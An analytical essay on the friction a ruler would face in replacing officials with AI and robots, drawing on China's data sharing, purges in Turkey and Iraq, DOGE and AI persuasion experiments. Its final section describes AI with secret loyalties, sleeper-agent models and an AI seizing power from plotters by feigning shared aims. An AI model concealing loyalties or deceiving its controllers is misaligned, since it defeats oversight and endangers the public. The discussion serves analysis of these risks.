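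The more testing a ruler skips, the more reliability he gives up. If machines run for a total of N hours without a failure, he can be 95% confident only that they fail less than about three times in every N hours. Suppose he tests ten robot guards for 100 hours each, or 1,000 hours in total, and sees no failures. The true rate could still be as high as about three failures per 1,000 hours. With 10,000 guards on duty, that would be about 30 failures every hour. The test also can't reveal a joint that wears out after 500 hours, because no robot has run for more than 100.

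Narayanan, in his debate with Cotra, stresses how much depends on the harm an error does, which varies widely across a ruler's tasks. An aide can rewrite a clumsy speech drafted by software, but a robot that opens the armoury to the wrong person can't take back the weapons. Shortcuts can kill people, as they did in 1978 at Willow Island, West Virginia, where builders of a cooling tower hung their scaffolding from concrete poured only the day before. It gave way and 51 workers died. The National Bureau of Standards found that the concrete had not yet gained enough strength.

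Failures can also cause delays. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended the company's permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service the next year. No regulator could stop a dictator from deploying robots, but soldiers might refuse to serve beside a robot they had seen shoot their comrades by mistake.

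Copies of one system also tend to fail together. Regulators estimated that all 3,791 cars in Waymo's flooding recall had the defect, because they depended on the same faulty software. Sharing software also meant the company could fix them all at once, and it could keep them off wet roads in the meantime. A ruler whose guards all ran the same software couldn't withdraw them during a riot while engineers repaired it. People trying to bring down a government would look for such a fault on purpose, whereas Waymo's cars met the floods by chance.

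## Governments that needed officials, records and obedience

China's central government has wanted to join up government databases for more than a decade. A powerful state should be able to do this quickly, since it requires no construction or year-long trial. China's record helps to distinguish delays caused by incompatible computers from delays caused by the officials who hold the data.

### Chinese agencies and their data

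China's social credit system began with plans for rating borrowers. After a 2014 government blueprint, it became a framework for punishing companies and people who break the law. *China’s Social Credit System in 2021*, from the Berlin research institute MERICS, explains that the system does not give each citizen a score. Instead, agencies keep files and blacklists. A company that one agency blacklists for selling unsafe food is supposed to face penalties from many others, but this works only if they can see the blacklist.

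Officials often couldn't rely on the central records. MERICS found that for various sector-specific blacklists, only 10% to 25% of the records reached the central databases, and even the best-standardised databases were no more than 90% complete. An official using a central list with 25% of the records would miss three offenders in four. One foreign company had a serious offence on one official platform and a clean record on another.

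Part of the problem was technical, and the state solved some of it. Agencies can't combine their files on a company if each identifies it differently, so the government assigned every company and organisation a standard number. MERICS judged that work largely complete. Caixin Global's *Divided Among Departments, Big Data Eludes Government* (2018) reports that in 2018 the State Council, China's cabinet, complained that financial regulators still had no common statistical framework, that data standards differed between markets, and that the regulators were unable to share information. An AI that had read every agency's definitions could probably translate between the standards within days, but it could not order one regulator to open its files to another.

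Officials had reasons to hold on to their data. Most Chinese government departments answer both to the equivalent department one level up and to the government of their own city or province, and what pleases one superior may embarrass the other. The Global Investigative Journalism Network lists lack of motivation as an obstacle and cites a China Daily report that pooled data could reveal departments doing the same work. A department that helped expose this duplication might lose part of its budget.

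GIJN also credits the social credit system with pushing agencies to share data, since the public website Credit China already held data from 39 central departments when it opened in June 2015. China Policy's *public data remains siloed* describes limited progress even after Premier Li Keqiang called for sharing in 2017. Both accounts can be true, because the 39 departments could each have sent some data and withheld the rest. Nobody has measured how much of the missing data was due to bad software and how much to reluctance, but work on identification numbers, which an order and a standard could fix, advanced much further than the sharing that depended on goodwill.

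False records are harder to deal with than missing ones. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning province admitted that its cities and counties had faked their fiscal figures for several years. Fear can make false reporting worse. Bodrumlu describes research on China in the 1950s, when local officials who had survived a purge exaggerated harvests to prove their loyalty, which deepened the famine.

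Analysis can sometimes get around a false record. Li Keqiang, when he ran Liaoning in 2007, told the American ambassador that he distrusted the province's output figures and watched electricity use, rail freight and bank loans instead. An AI could make thousands of such comparisons, but each one needs independent evidence of what happened, and an inspector who took a bribe to skip a visit may leave none.

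The government could also move fast when it had a single urgent purpose. During the Covid-19 pandemic, agencies quickly used the social credit system against people who evaded quarantine. Cities issued phone codes to control who could travel, and in June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of 1,317 people red to stop customers of failing rural banks from coming to protest. The city later disciplined five officials. Linking the records had given local officials a power that the central government had not meant them to use this way.

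Later reforms have targeted institutions more than software. China set up a National Data Bureau in 2023, and since August 2025 a national regulation has required agencies to share government data. The State Council was still writing such rules eight years after the premier's call, which suggests that its earlier orders had not been enough. MERICS notes that domestic security platforms were an important exception, advancing rapidly and with far fewer limits than social credit. A ruler who cared mainly about surveillance would therefore be wrong to treat the blacklists as typical.

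### Turkey's dismissals

A government can also remove the officials who stand in its way. In July 2016, part of Turkey's armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. His government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States whose movement had once helped the ruling party take control of the courts and the police. It then dismissed public employees by decree.

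Bodrumlu (2024) compiled the published dismissal lists in a master's thesis, *The Role of Bureaucratic Purges in Shaping Public Service Provision*. The official total over two years was 125,678 dismissals, net of some reinstatements. A single decree on 1 September 2016 removed 50,732 people. The dismissals in 2016 amounted to about 2.3% of all public employees. The Stockholm Center for Freedom, a critic of the government, gives a higher figure of 162,239 in *Turkey’s post-coup purge created a decade of ‘civil death,’ rights group says*. That figure includes dismissals under later procedures, and a ruling-party lawmaker cited it in parliament.

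The education ministry lost 28,163 people that September night, mostly teachers, about two weeks before the school year began. Within five months, by the end of the first semester, it employed about 882,000 teachers, up from 863,000 the year before. But Bodrumlu compared districts that had lost many teachers with districts that had lost few, and estimated that the dismissals cut scores in the high-school entrance exam by 4.6% to 7.4%. The ministry was also absorbing pupils from private schools that the government had closed, which may explain some of the fall.

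Bodrumlu found that police dismissals had no significant effect on overall crime rates, and that property crime fell where dismissals were heavier. The police already contained rival factions that could fill the empty posts, and the government had started moving against Gülen's followers there before the coup attempt. Recorded property crime may also have fallen because there were fewer officers to record thefts.

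The courts took longest to recover. OSW's *From purges to a ‘new Turkey’* (2016) reports that 3,600 judges and public prosecutors had been removed by early November 2016. In 2020 Reuters calculated that at least 45% of Turkey's roughly 21,000 judges and prosecutors had three years' experience or less. New judges can learn the law from books, and AI could help them a great deal, but many judges and prosecutors were still inexperienced four years after the dismissals.

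These dismissals did less damage to the Turkish state than they might have done to a new one. Erdoğan's party had governed since 2002 and knew much about the people it had appointed. It also had supporters ready to take the jobs, and more than 96% of public employees stayed at work.

### Iraq after 2003

The American-led occupation of Iraq had far less to work with. In May 2003 its governing authority dismissed everyone in the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath Party. According to the Middle East Institute, it also removed full party members of any rank from the three highest levels of management in ministries, state companies, universities and hospitals. A second order dissolved the defence ministry and the army, which had nearly 400,000 soldiers.

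About 10,000 people left office within three months, according to evidence given to Britain's official Iraq Inquiry (2016). The education ministry had dismissed 16,149 people by June 2004, and the authorities then ordered many of them back, according to the International Center for Transitional Justice (ICTJ, 2013). According to a separate summary of the ICTJ's findings, the policy was badly designed because the authorities dismissed people for their rank in the party, whatever they had done, and lacked accurate data about whom they were removing.

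The Inquiry concluded that these early decisions had a "significant and lasting negative impact" on Iraq. One senior occupation official, Andy Bearpark, told the Inquiry that some of the effects were probably less severe than critics claimed, though he admitted he had no evidence for this. The effect is hard to isolate because looters had gutted most of the ministry buildings a month before the order, and an insurgency soon followed.

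Any recovery took years. Parliament did not ease the ban on former party members until 2008. The new army collapsed at Mosul in June 2014, 11 years after the old one was dissolved, when a much smaller Islamic State force took the city. Later that year the prime minister announced that 50,000 soldiers on the payroll did not exist or did not turn up. Their commanders had been collecting the pay. An auditor using AI might have found the false names sooner by comparing payrolls with phone records or ration deliveries, but the commanders who profited would have controlled some of those records too.

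The two countries lost people who did many kinds of work, and software could have taken over only part of each job.

| People lost | Work that capable software could do | Work that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish teachers | Lesson materials, marking, explanations for keen pupils | Keeping order, noticing a child who has stopped trying |
| Turkish judges | Legal research, drafts, scheduling | Rulings that the parties and the police accept |
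| Turkish police | Reports, searches through records | Patrols, arrests, informants who trust an officer |
| Senior Iraqi officials | Budgets, payrolls, purchase orders | Knowing whom to ask, getting subordinates to act |
| Iraqi soldiers | Planning, supply accounts | Guarding a place and being willing to fight for it |

Even the paperwork would have been hard to hand over in Baghdad in 2003, because many of the files had burned. Iraq's power stations depended on engineers who had kept them going through 12 years of sanctions with improvised repairs. An AI could have worked out new repairs from first principles, but only if someone at the plant could tell it what changes the previous engineers had made.

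### Outsiders with an order from the top

Neither Turkey nor Iraq had software that could read a ministry's files. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a cost-cutting effort in which outsiders tried to get into US government records quickly in 2025, with strong support from above and some help from AI. President Donald Trump created it on his first day in office, 20 January, and Elon Musk led it in public. An elected government ran it, and courts could and did restrain it, so it was not a seizure of power. But because it happened more or less in public, it shows how fast outsiders can obtain and combine official data.

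DOGE got into government systems within days. On 28 January most federal employees received an email offering them a way to resign, sent through a new system that could reach the whole workforce at once. By early February DOGE staff had access to the Treasury systems that pay most of the government's bills, and the career official in charge of them had objected and left. The acting head of the Social Security Administration, which runs state pensions, also left that month after a dispute over access, and a more cooperative official replaced her.

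Courts then slowed the work. On 8 February a federal judge in New York blocked DOGE's access to the Treasury systems, and from April another judge on the case let individual staff back in after training and vetting. On 20 March a judge in Maryland barred the team from personal data at Social Security. The Supreme Court lifted that restriction 78 days later, on 6 June. A government that ignored judges would have avoided these delays. It would also have lost some information, because officials disclosed in the Treasury case that they had mistakenly given one young engineer the power to change a payment system he was meant only to read.

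Agencies had mixed results combining their data. On the day of the Social Security ruling, Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records. Within about two months, the homeland security department had linked its citizenship-checking system to Social Security numbers, which suggests the technical work is quick once agencies agree. But Social Security's citizenship records are out of date for many immigrants who have since become citizens. When immigration officials asked the tax service that summer for the addresses of 1.28 million people, it could match only about 47,000.

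Some errors came from not knowing the records. Musk suggested that Social Security might be paying millions of dead people, because its files listed people with implausible ages. The agency's inspector general had explained in 2023 that 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier had no recorded date of death and that almost none of them received payments. This friction was purely cognitive, since anyone who had read the report would have known this, and a good AI would have read it.

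AI also made its own errors. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a DOGE engineer wrote a tool that used a language model to pick out contracts to cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and found that the tool read only the opening of each contract and had valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, when some were worth thousands. The engineer acknowledged flaws and said staff would check the results. A system from 2026 would be unlikely to misread contracts so badly, but someone would still need to tell it which services a hospital can't do without.

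Dismissals caused further delay. In February the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons laid off a few hundred people, by most accounts, and reversed most of the layoffs within days. Managers then struggled to reach some of the employees because their email no longer worked. In November the government's personnel chief told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body, eight months before its mandate was due to end.

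Obtaining data took days or weeks, and understanding it took longer. The outsiders mostly met staff who disagreed with them but kept the systems running. Officials who thought the new government was illegitimate might have been less cooperative.

### Whether AI could win consent

In all these cases, somebody failed to win over officials. The most optimistic reply to social friction is that superhuman AI could persuade them, and there is now strong evidence that AI can out-argue people.

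Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, and the table shows how much more the other participants' ratings shifted than the control group's.

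| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 such workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

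In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, and fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised them by 6.6 pence.

AI's advantage came largely from volume. Debaters took 95 seconds to write about 54 words per message, while AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. If volume is what matters, a much more intelligent system may not do much better, because the reader can take in only so many claims in 14 minutes. That is a guess, since the experiments included no such system.

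The effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

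A regime could repeat its message far more often than a research team can, and it might control the platforms on which people talk. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would have a lasting cumulative effect. Hackenburg and colleagues think that how often people meet a message may matter more than how persuasive each meeting is, which would favour a government whose people cannot easily avoid its messages. But their participants were volunteers who received about £12 an hour to keep reading, whereas a striking dockworker could simply stop.

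The larger difference is what the persuader wants. Someone who shifts a few points on a tax policy loses nothing, and the £1 was money the participant had only just received. A soldier who fires on a crowd may face prosecution if the regime falls, and he may have a cousin in the crowd. He also has to judge whether his comrades will obey, because it is dangerous to be the only one who refuses or the only one who shoots. Arguments can change what he thinks of the order, but they can't guarantee that the ruler will still be there next year, and a ruler who has already broken the constitution has trouble making believable promises. The opposition may also have a persuasive AI.

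Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not do much better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. The evidence therefore hasn't refuted this prediction, though it leaves less room for it than before. AI clearly beat trained people at changing opinions and at getting people to make a small sacrifice for a good cause. Nobody has tested it at getting people to make a large sacrifice for a cause they reject, and it's hard to see how anyone could do so ethically.

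Fear also makes support hard to measure, because people under a dictatorship have good reason to say they agree even when they don't. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. A usurper's AI could report that it had persuaded 90% of the civil service without any reliable way to check, just as Chinese officials in the 1950s could report harvests that nobody had gathered.

### Whether authoritarian states build faster

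Some people expect authoritarian rule to reduce friction. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a country could lose the race to AGI but still dominate industry.

The case for this is strongest where the need for permission causes delay. A government that doesn't face voters can override objections to a factory, move workers, and hold down household consumption so that more output goes into new machines. Binder's model suggests that holding down consumption would matter a great deal. China already opens factories in less than half the time Western countries take.

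China is an unusual example, however. Its builders became fast over decades, with thousands of suppliers nearby and local governments competing for investment. A general who took over a country last month would have none of that. The Chinese state also failed for years to get its own agencies to submit their blacklists. Local officials gain from building factories, which the central government can see from the air, but they expose themselves by sharing records.

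Good information is also scarcer under such governments. A reader of the podcast's page suggested that AI could take over the calculating that market prices do, but would find it harder to learn what people want and what they would accept in return, since only they know and they may not tell. Official claims of fast growth may be unreliable too. In a 2022 study, the economist Luis Martínez compared reported growth with satellite measurements of night-time light and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. If local officials report output that doesn't exist, planners who feed the figures to an AI will order the wrong things.

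An authoritarian government could have an advantage in large, visible projects if its rule is settled, but a much smaller one if it is still working out who will obey it.

### Trusting the AI and the people who made it

A ruler who replaced officials with software would also have to trust whoever built it. Forethought's paper *AI-Enabled Coups* warns of AI with secret loyalties, which appears to serve the law or the public while pursuing its builders' interests. The paper notes that researchers have already made "sleeper agents", models that hide a trained behaviour until some signal appears. The head of an AI company could have AI workers build the same loyalty into each new generation of models without any other human knowing.

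Their concern is for the public, but the problem is just as serious for a ruler whose AI someone else built. Forethought expects secret loyalties to be hardest to detect when the developer is technically far ahead of the inspectors, and a new regime's inspectors would probably be far behind. The developer could also have power over the ruler without hiding anything. Hackenburg and colleagues note that whoever supplies persuasive AI can decide which positions it will argue for, and that giving all users equal access would not remove this influence.

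The developer may not know how the system will behave either, as OpenAI's doubts about GPT-6.1 Astra showed. Forethought describes a case in which plotters seize power with the help of AI that only pretends to share their aims, and then lose that power to the AI.

Testing helps with some of this. A ruler's engineers can check whether a system makes mistakes, since mistakes turn up in ordinary work, but disloyalty may not turn up until betrayal has a chance of succeeding, which could be years later and only once. Rulers have long had this problem with generals. A commander may serve perfectly for ten years because he never had a chance of winning a revolt, and no amount of thinking about his service record will reveal what he would do if he had one. An AI's inner workings can at least be studied, so better science might eventually make its loyalty easier to check than a person's. AI could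 speed up that research, which is cognitive work, but the ruler would then have to trust the AI that did the checking.

Many autocrats have responded to doubts about their generals by dividing their forces. Saddam Hussein had a regular army, a Republican Guard and a Special Republican Guard, with separate commanders and overlapping duties. They cooperated badly, but he accepted this because it made a coup harder. A ruler who thought about AI in the same way would not want one system connected to the police, the payroll and the barracks, even if connecting them were easy. He would deliberately keep some of the friction and pay people to maintain it.
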